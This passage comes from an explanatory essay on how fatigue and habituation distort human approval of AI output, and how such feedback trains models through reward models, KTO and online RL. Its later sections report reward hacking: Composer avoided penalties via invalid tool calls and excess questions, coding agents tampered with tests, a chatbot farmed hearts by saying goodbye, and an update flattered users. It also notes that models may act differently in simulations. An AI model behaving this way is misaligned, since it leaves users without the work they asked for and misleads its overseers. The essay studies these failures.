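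The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that psychologists should dismiss the finding because no psychological mechanism could produce a pattern that strong. That is a good reason to think something besides fatigue contributed, but fatigue could still have had a smaller effect.

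Newer data from the same setting show a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, analysed 804 newly collected rulings in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The team kept the last 5% of cases, which they say may be one reason the decline was gentler. They report that the presence of a lawyer did not explain the decline, and they found little sign that judges' planning around breaks was the main cause.

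These results make it less likely that the whole pattern is an artefact, but they are weak evidence for fatigue. Meier and colleagues were studying how early release affects reoffending, so they did not need to establish why the rulings changed, and they mention hunger and mood as other possibilities. Officials told them that the prison service set the case order at random, whereas the 2011 paper attributed it to the lawyers' arrival times.

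### Larger tests of decision fatigue

The 2011 interpretation drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that people use up their self-control by exerting it. Glöckner reports that when 23 laboratories tested this together in 2016, with 2,142 participants, they found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. An earlier analysis of published experiments, corrected for journals' tendency to print positive results, also put the effect between slightly negative and small. These results remove much of the reason for expecting a large effect, but they don't show that judges never tire, because a day in court may tire people more than a laboratory task does, as Glöckner acknowledges.

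In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found little evidence of decision fatigue among judges. They examined 96,318 hearings in a large American city, where 41 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Judges released far more defendants at the beginning of a shift than several hours later, but most of the difference came from changes in the defendants' charges and criminal records. After adjusting for these, release rates fell by about six percentage points before lunch and before dinner, and stayed level in the sessions after meals. If rest restored the judges, the rates should have recovered after a break, but they did not.

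The same study contains a closer parallel to machine recommendations, because prosecutors often ask for bail and a tired judge could simply agree. In 39,157 of the cases, Shroff and Vamvourellis checked whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as a session went on, and found no effect of either the time or the meal break. Their measure was coarse, since it counted a judge who set a small bail as agreeing with a prosecutor who had asked for a large one.

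Court studies have found effects in different directions. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found that judges in an Arkansas traffic court dismissed fewer charges at the end of an arraignment session than at the beginning. Here too, letting the charge stand may be the easier option. But in studies of this kind, a changing mix of cases can look like a change in the judge unless cases are assigned to judges and times nearly at random.

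The telephone health service in Sweden comes close to that. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses who answer calls and rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. Calls go to the available nurses in an essentially random order. Earlier studies had found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day, which many researchers attributed to fatigue. Andersson and colleagues object that most such studies chose their measures after seeing the data, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits. They developed their analysis on an earlier set of calls, then publicly committed to it before getting access to the new data.

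The main comparison was between morning and afternoon nurses in the early afternoon, when their shifts overlapped. The morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been working for just over half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same pool. If fatigue mattered, the morning nurses should have given higher ratings, to be on the safe side, and should have relied more on their personal default, the rating they most often gave for that type of complaint. A second comparison looked at busy runs of calls before and after breaks.

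Neither prediction held. The morning nurses' odds of choosing their default were 7% higher (plausible range: 6% lower to 20% higher), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (roughly zero to 0.10). Around breaks, both estimates were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Andersson and colleagues calculate that the data in each test were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio is partly a result of their method, which allowed for enormous effects in advance and so favours "no effect" whenever the estimate is small. The ranges are a better guide, and they are compatible with a slight effect but not with one close to the size reported in the parole study.

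The nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. A researcher who used time of day as a measure of fatigue could have reported this difference as strong evidence that fatigue affected the ratings. More likely, the evening callers differed from the morning callers, for instance because local clinics close in the evening.

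The study covers 231,076 calls, but the overlap comparison used 9,648 and the comparison around breaks used at most 3,794. The researchers inferred tiredness from the work the nurses had done, without asking them how they felt. Software guided the nurses through the caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady. Still, this is the strongest test of the idea in ordinary work, and it suggests that a normal shift of skilled decisions changes judgements very little.

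Writing on AI oversight often omits the dispute over decision fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists decision fatigue among the "well-studied mechanisms" that weaken human review, and describes how repeated approval requests make that review reflexive. Researchers have studied decision fatigue extensively but have not agreed that it has much effect. If review does become reflexive, habituation may be the better explanation, since most approval requests require far less thought than deciding a parole case or advising a sick caller.

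### When the easy response is to dismiss

Fatigue and habituation should both push people towards the easier response, so whether they raise or lower the acceptance rate depends on which response is easier. In the parole hearings, the easier response was refusal. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) expected family doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and opioids as the day went on, because they classed prescribing as the less effortful choice. With a recommender, the screen's designer often decides which response is easier. In the emissions task described earlier, workers rejected fewer figures when a rejection meant typing in a correction.

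A typical alert in clinical software interrupts a doctor to warn that two drugs may interact. Dismissing it with a click is easier than rethinking the prescription. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of such warnings in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, because the software warns about combinations that the doctor has already considered.

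In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues investigated what drives this behaviour. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software issued both drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

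Workload, such as the number of patients, made no clear difference to how clinicians responded to reminders, which counts against general tiredness as the explanation. Their responses to newly introduced reminders also did not fade over time, whereas simple habituation would predict a decline. Dismissing a repeated reminder may be a reasonable adjustment, because the reminder adds little new information. The mix of patients may also contribute, since those who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated conditions, and a clinician can't act on everything in one visit.

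Whatever the cause, a system that learned from these clicks would record falling agreement with its advice, even if the advice were right every time. Part of the fall would come from how often the software had repeated its advice.

### When the easy response is to approve

Coding agents usually make approving easier than rejecting. Claude Code, the agent from the trial with the analysts, has by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Approving lets the work continue, while rejecting means the user has to work out what to do instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

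Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. Users who were simply too tired to object would likely have approved the plans too.

That contrast fits habituation, because permission prompts are frequent and look alike, while each plan is different. It also fits users adjusting reasonably to what they are asked to approve. Most commands are routine and safe, as Anthropic notes, and a 97% approval rate would be about right if 97% of them deserved approval. A user may also reject a plan just to have part of it changed.

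Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and for nearly all of them the rule allowed practically any command. Some 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for this type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% therefore excludes many decisions that users no longer make one by one. One click on "don't ask again" accepts every later command of that kind, including ones the user has never seen.

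To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

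The fall from 17% to 5% is large in relative terms, but repetition explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may already have had the habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to the test environment.

The last possibility is the main reason for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. By the formula above, a tester who thinks nothing in the environment matters has no reason to check. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so the false override rate is unknown.

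The decline over a session is harder to interpret than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with, or may have had tasks that triggered more prompts. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in the late group, and if there were only 100, the 5% would be five people.

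If the decline is real, it could have several causes. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may be tired, may have stopped reading, or may have concluded that the prompts are nearly always safe. Even if reasonable, believing the prompts are safe is a poor explanation on its own for approving something clearly dangerous, because a quick glance would have been enough to spot the danger. But it could explain why people stopped glancing.

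Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The post announced that Claude Code would by default replace most permission prompts with an automatic check, and evidence that people review prompts badly supports that decision. The count of 143 could still be correct, especially as an outside vendor recorded the responses, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to repeat the test independently, with the dangerous command placed at random and something at stake for the testers.

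Together with the clinical alerts, these figures are consistent with repetition moving people towards the easier response, which lowers acceptance in one setting and raises it in the other. They give weaker support to the idea that tiredness causes this shift, since neither the nurses nor the bail judges drifted towards a default as they worked. The two settings also differ in many other ways, including the people, the stakes and how often the system is right. A direct test would show everyone the same commands but make one response harder, randomly assigning half the participants to type a reason before rejecting a command and the other half to type one before approving it. If repetition favours the easier response, approvals should rise over the session in the first group and fall in the second.

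### Months of supervising an agent

A rest or a redesigned prompt might restore attention within a day, but not a lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually erodes the skills needed to supervise them well. Their argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, and so is less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

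Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who approve an agent's work. A programmer who used to write code now reads code written by an agent, which often works faster than anyone could follow. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but developers who rely on them get less practice at reading code closely to find errors the shortcuts miss. Someone who learns programming with an agent may never acquire that skill.

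Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they say, while an agent takes actions and expects the person to authorise them, which requires following a plan with many steps as it unfolds. They also say that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. These differences make the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence includes programmers' own accounts of losing focus and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, neither of which measures whether long-term users of agents catch fewer errors.

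Catch rates over months would be better evidence, ideally with some people randomly assigned to keep doing part of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, which they would take as a sign of growing acquiescence. That measure is ambiguous on its own, because disagreement should also fall if the agent improves. Planted errors, which they also recommend, would distinguish acquiescence from improvement.

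Reviewer fatigue can also affect what the agent learns. A tired reviewer might accept a plan that an alert reviewer would not approve, because it reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The strength of this effect depends on how the developer uses each acceptance or rejection to update the model.

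## How acceptances and rejections become training updates

Some developers use records of acceptances and rejections to hide suggestions that people would probably reject, while others use them to change what the model suggests. None of the common methods can determine why a person accepted a suggestion, but they differ in what they change and in how easily approval can rise without the model becoming more useful.

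| Method | What goes in | What training changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance filter | Facts about each situation, and whether the person accepted | A small separate model | A decision to show or hide each suggestion |
| Reinforcement learning on the response | Each suggestion, and a number for the person's response | The recommender itself | Suggestions that earn higher numbers |
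| Reward model | Pairs of answers, and which one people preferred | A scoring model, then the recommender | Answers that score well |
| Single-label training | Single answers marked good or bad | The recommender itself | More answers like the good ones |

### Hiding weak suggestions

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, appears to have used an acceptance filter. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that Copilot computed a score from 11 facts about the situation, including the programming language and the characters just before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. They don't know what the score predicted, but their best guess is the chance that the programmer would accept the suggestion.

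Logistic regression, the technique behind the score, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To predict acceptance, training would adjust the weights until the number tended to be high where people had accepted suggestions and low where they had not. One of Copilot's 11 facts was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so Copilot could show a line of code to someone who had just accepted a suggestion but hide the same line from someone who had just rejected one.

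A filter is cheap to train, but it leaves the model that writes the suggestions unchanged, so it can't make any of them better.

### Rewarding the response directly

Cursor, which makes a code editor, wanted its model to stop producing weak suggestions in the first place. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (the rule for choosing what to do in each situation) to increase a number called the reward.

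In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The developer can move the threshold by changing the rewards. If an acceptance earned 0.9 and a rejection lost 0.1, the average reward would be positive at any chance above 10%, and the editor would interrupt the user far more often. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

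The *p* in this formula is the chance that someone presses Tab for any reason. Suppose programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time if they read each one carefully, but habit raises this to 30%. The average reward rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so training favours suggestions of this kind when it would otherwise have suppressed them.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The model behaves partly at random, so it tries different actions in similar situations. Training then makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. The formula is

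∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) ].

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and *J* is the average reward. The situation *s* is the state of the programmer's code, and the action *a* is showing a particular suggestion or none. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation, and *R* is the reward that follows. ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over what happens when the current model is in use. Each record therefore changes the parameters in proportion to the reward, making its action more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

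Suppose a single parameter controls whether the model shows a certain suggestion, and the model currently shows it half the time. With the standard way of converting a parameter into a probability, an acceptance raises the parameter by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and a rejection lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, with both amounts multiplied by a small step size. One acceptance cancels three rejections, so the updates balance at an acceptance rate of 25%.

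### Why the data has to be fresh

The formula averages over actions chosen by the current model, but after an update, the existing records describe the previous model's actions. If the old version often proposed whole functions and the new one mostly proposes single lines, the old logs contain few reactions to the kind of suggestion programmers now see. Developers can give more weight to old records that resemble the new model's behaviour, but this becomes less reliable as the versions become less alike. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

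In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One copy was trained on conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on a measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% better on a measure of how many users engaged at all. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the older conversations alone were enough to make one copy perform worse.

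Few outsiders can run this kind of experiment, because it needs many users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. The team's editor plug-in reports a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion counts as rejecting it. The team had too few users to train on, so it had a language model rate the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than the rating of a model about 20 times larger. But a language model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so this is weak evidence about learning from people.

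### Results in use

Cursor's new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Together these figures imply that programmers accept about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, with fewer interruptions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

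Hiding suggestions could account for nearly all of this increase. If a company hid 21% of its suggestions and users would have accepted none of them, the acceptance rate would rise by 27% even if the remaining suggestions were no better. Real hiding is never that precise, so some of the remaining suggestions probably did improve, but the two published figures aren't enough to tell how many.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's use of the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's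 edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

These gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which might explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, persistence is a stricter test than a click, because a programmer who accepts a bad edit and soon discovers the problem will usually change the edit.

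Tencent's cloud division goes further and trains on what the programmer finally wrote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they record the code that remains once a programmer has finished with a gap in a file, use another language model to trim it to a suitable length, and train the completion model to produce it. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A correction contains more information than a rejection because it shows what the programmer wanted instead. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as ground truth, although it can include faulty suggestions that the programmer accepted without reading.

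### Learning from comparisons

A chatbot's replies are harder to reward than code suggestions, because most users never press anything to accept or reject them. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to score answers consistently with those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

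The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For two answers A and B with scores *r*(A) and *r*(B),

probability that people prefer A = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, −log(probability of the choice people made), averaged over all comparisons. The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred answer one point higher and 1.31 when it scores that answer one point lower, so mistakes change the scores more.

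Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would change nothing. A score is therefore a poor measure of how good an answer is in absolute terms. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they picked the prompts with the lowest scores to find those their model handled badly. Long conversations generally scored lower, and the selection had four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

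When the developer trains the chatbot, the reward is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write the quantity to maximise as

average score − β × drift,

where β sets how strict the penalty is, and drift is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Without the penalty, training can find text that scores well but isn't even grammatical.

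A reward model can score millions of answers after people have judged only a sample, but its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those in the sample. For example, when the reward model compared version 12 of Meta's character model with the previous version on conversations from users, it scored version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, though they base that limit on only a few versions.

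Reward models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on the latest batch of those comparisons, but only 57.2% on the next month's. Adding the new comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on them to 72.1%.

### Learning from single labels

Most feedback rates one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without a second answer for comparison. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can learn directly from such labels. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

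KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model and measures how much more likely the current model is than the copy to give the labelled answer:

*r* = log( π(answer) / π_frozen(answer) ).

It compares *r* with a reference point *z*₀, an estimate of how far the current model has drifted from the copy overall. Each label then has a value:

- for a good answer, σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))
- for a bad answer, σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

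Training raises the average value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the reference point. The parameter β controls how soon the value levels off. The developer can also weight good and bad labels differently. The weights are equal by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when the good labels together counted as much as the bad ones, or up to one and a half times as much. This differs from the *Guide*, which explains that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect.

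Because σ flattens out at both ends, a label has little effect when it strongly matches or strongly contradicts what the model has already learned. If most of the data pushes the model away from an answer, one mistaken thumbs-up won't reverse that. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against noise but risks ignoring correct examples that are hard to learn. It protects against scattered errors, but not against a habit that most users share, because that habit produces consistent labels.

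On models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. In one test on school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO also still performed well when the researchers removed 90% of the good examples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's formula to train models that write code.

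The researchers made most of those labels, though, by splitting up comparison data, marking each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. Feedback from everyday conversations is messier. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a language model to find praise and complaints in two large collections of chatbot conversations, then trained two small models on that feedback with KTO. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the first model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other. The second model's score hardly changed with one collection but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the other.

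Some of the noise came from interpreting the messages. When the language model sorted every user message into praise, complaint or neither, its labels matched the researchers' only 55% of the time.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

A company can choose its paid raters, give them written guidelines and have them compare two answers side by side, with time to read both. But the raters didn't ask the question, won't use the answer, and may care about different things from the people who will. They also disagree with one another. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against one randomly chosen annotator's answers, training seemed to achieve almost nothing, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

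Ordinary users know what they wanted but seldom report whether they got it. About 0.1% of messages on Meta's general chatbot receive a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). People also liked some of the replies that received no heart.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) handles this by separating whether the user liked an answer from whether the user bothered to react, since a log combines the two. Suppose users like 60 of 100 answers but copy only six, all of them among the 60. A system that treats a missing reaction as disapproval would be wrong about 54 of the 94 answers that nobody copied.

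Despite this, Han and colleagues were able to train a model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average estimate closely tracked the change in hearts in live tests (a correlation of 0.95). They then used the estimate as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on paid annotators' judgements. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

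The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Neither the score nor the number of hearts is ground truth, and users may value warmth that the annotators' guidelines leave out. But few people give hearts, and they tend to do so in emotional conversations, so this reward fits everyone's chatbot to the tastes of a small group.

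The team behind Meta's characters tried similar signals and decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. They found four problems:

- **Delay:** users tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
- **Endings:** people often react as a conversation closes, when pleasantries and flattery are common.
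- **Topic:** some kinds of chat attract far more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict reactions from the topic without judging the reply.
- **Earlier messages:** a reaction may reflect the mood of the conversation so far more than the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues kept paid annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward and used users' reactions only to help choose which of several generated replies to train on. Users still influenced the end of each round, because the team judged new versions by engagement in live tests.

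Users can also approve of things a company doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people praised a chatbot for complying with improper requests. Hearts are similarly biased against refusals, including justified ones. In 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to a ChatGPT update that turned out to flatter users, as a later section describes.

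Other results are more encouraging. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from one of the collections that Liu and colleagues used. They trained a reward model that matched or outperformed conventional ones and improved as more users contributed. The filtering may matter a great deal, since their method was designed to keep only reliable feedback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, calls users the most faithful judges of coding agents and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private benchmark after training on their feedback. Feedback seems to work better for coding than for casual conversation, perhaps because programmers soon find out whether code runs.

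### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want. Composer did this in two ways, both by exploiting gaps in how Cursor converted events into rewards.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. When Composer made a genuine attempt at a difficult task and failed, it received a negative reward, which made such attempts less likely. An invalid call brought no penalty, so training gradually shifted Composer towards making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative.

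The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply that only asked a question could not lose reward for bad code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured asking them far more often than that, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate. They haven't published the new function.

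Both cases work like the Tab example, where showing nothing earns zero reward and so beats any suggestion whose average reward is negative. This was intended for Tab, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it to try.

### Do real users make gaming easier to notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a company trains on live use, but argue that a model is also less likely to get away with it. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report.

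Cursor reported in May 2026 that training Composer 2.5 on large numbers of artificial tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. Federico Cassano, a researcher at the company, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. Training on real use avoids tricks that work only in a simulation.

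But developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Without involving users, the Qwen team trained coding agents on tasks where the reward depended on passing automated tests. Some agents passed by looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring each step the agents took, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

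The Composer cases only partly support the argument. Both hacks left users without the work they had asked for, so they had reason to complain. But Cursor's monitoring caught the excessive questions, and the post doesn't mention complaints revealing either problem. Users' reactions alone couldn't correct the model, because the reward calculation left out the failures.

Meta's hearts are a clearer counterexample, because users rewarded the hack. People often give a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As Han and colleagues increased the weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then to 2.8%. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was still typing. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations. Judged by hearts alone, that version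 would have seemed the best of the three, because it received the most.

Users' reactions to OpenAI's flattering update first helped to hide its fault and later helped to expose it. Before the launch, users in a small live test seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company launched the update because of the users' positive signals. Within three days of starting the release, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that the behaviour was unacceptable.

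Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Their reasoning is strongest for reward hacking that quickly causes a problem the user can see, such as a broken command or a missing edit. A faulty edit that looks right produces no bug report and stays in the codebase, so the model is rewarded for it if the reward is based on whether edits persist.

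## How the choice of what to show limits what is learned

People can respond only to what a recommender shows them. If a code editor hides a suggestion because its predicted chance of acceptance is low, no programmer can prove the prediction wrong by accepting it. Exposure, meaning which options the system shows and how often, therefore determines which mistakes the data can correct. This would be true even if every response were sincere, rather than a result of habit or tiredness.

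### Two items and ten trials each

Suppose a shop's website can recommend item A or item B. People would accept A 50% of the time and B 60% of the time, so B is the better choice. The system starts with no information, so it shows each item ten times. By chance, six people accept A and four accept B. From then on, the system always shows the item with the higher recorded acceptance rate.

The shop recommends only A because A has the higher recorded acceptance rate. As more responses come in, that rate falls from 60% towards its true value of 50%, which is still above the 40% recorded for B. B's recorded rate stays at 40% because customers no longer get the chance to accept or reject it. B's true rate is 60%, so the shop loses about ten acceptances in every 100 recommendations, and it can't detect the loss from its records.

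An unlucky run could still push A's recorded rate below 40% and give B another trial, but there is only about a 15% chance that this ever happens. The mistake can also occur without an unusual start, since after ten trials each, A leads about 25% of the time and the two items tie another 16% of the time.

Both estimates were wrong at first, but only A's error went away. The system keeps showing an item it overestimates, so new responses bring the estimate down, but it stops showing an item it underestimates, so that error can last indefinitely. A partly random policy, like the one Cursor trains for its Tab model, would occasionally show B again. A later section covers this kind of exploration and its drawbacks.

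### Why more data can leave the estimates wrong

Giving every item more trials doesn't always make the ratings reliable. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) analyses a platform where people can choose any item, however low its ranking, and then rate it. Different kinds of people choose high-ranked and low-ranked items, so the ratings are misleading.

In their model, the value of an item to a person is

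*V* = *Q* + θ + ε.

*Q* is the item's quality, which is the same for everyone. θ is the person's own liking for the item, which the person knows in advance but the platform doesn't. ε is luck. The platform gives each item a score *s* based on earlier ratings, and each person picks the item with the highest *s* + θ. People would choose perfectly if every score equalled *Q*. But if the platform averages ratings, its scores also include the personal liking of the people who chose each item.

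A hypothetical travel site lists 100 hotels. Each traveller has a 2% chance of a special liking for any given hotel, perhaps because of its location, which adds one point to their rating of a stay there. The Harbour has a quality of 0.6 and the Station has 0.5. While the site ranks the Harbour first, most of the Harbour's guests are people with no special liking for any hotel, and its ratings average about 0.73. Only people with a special liking for the Station choose it, so its ratings average 1.5 and it overtakes the Harbour in the ranking, even though the Harbour is the better hotel.

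Schmit and Riquelme prove that with all-or-nothing liking of this kind, scores based on plain averages never become reliable if the difference in quality between the two best items is less than

(1 − *p*)^*K* / ((1 − *p*)^*K* + *p*),

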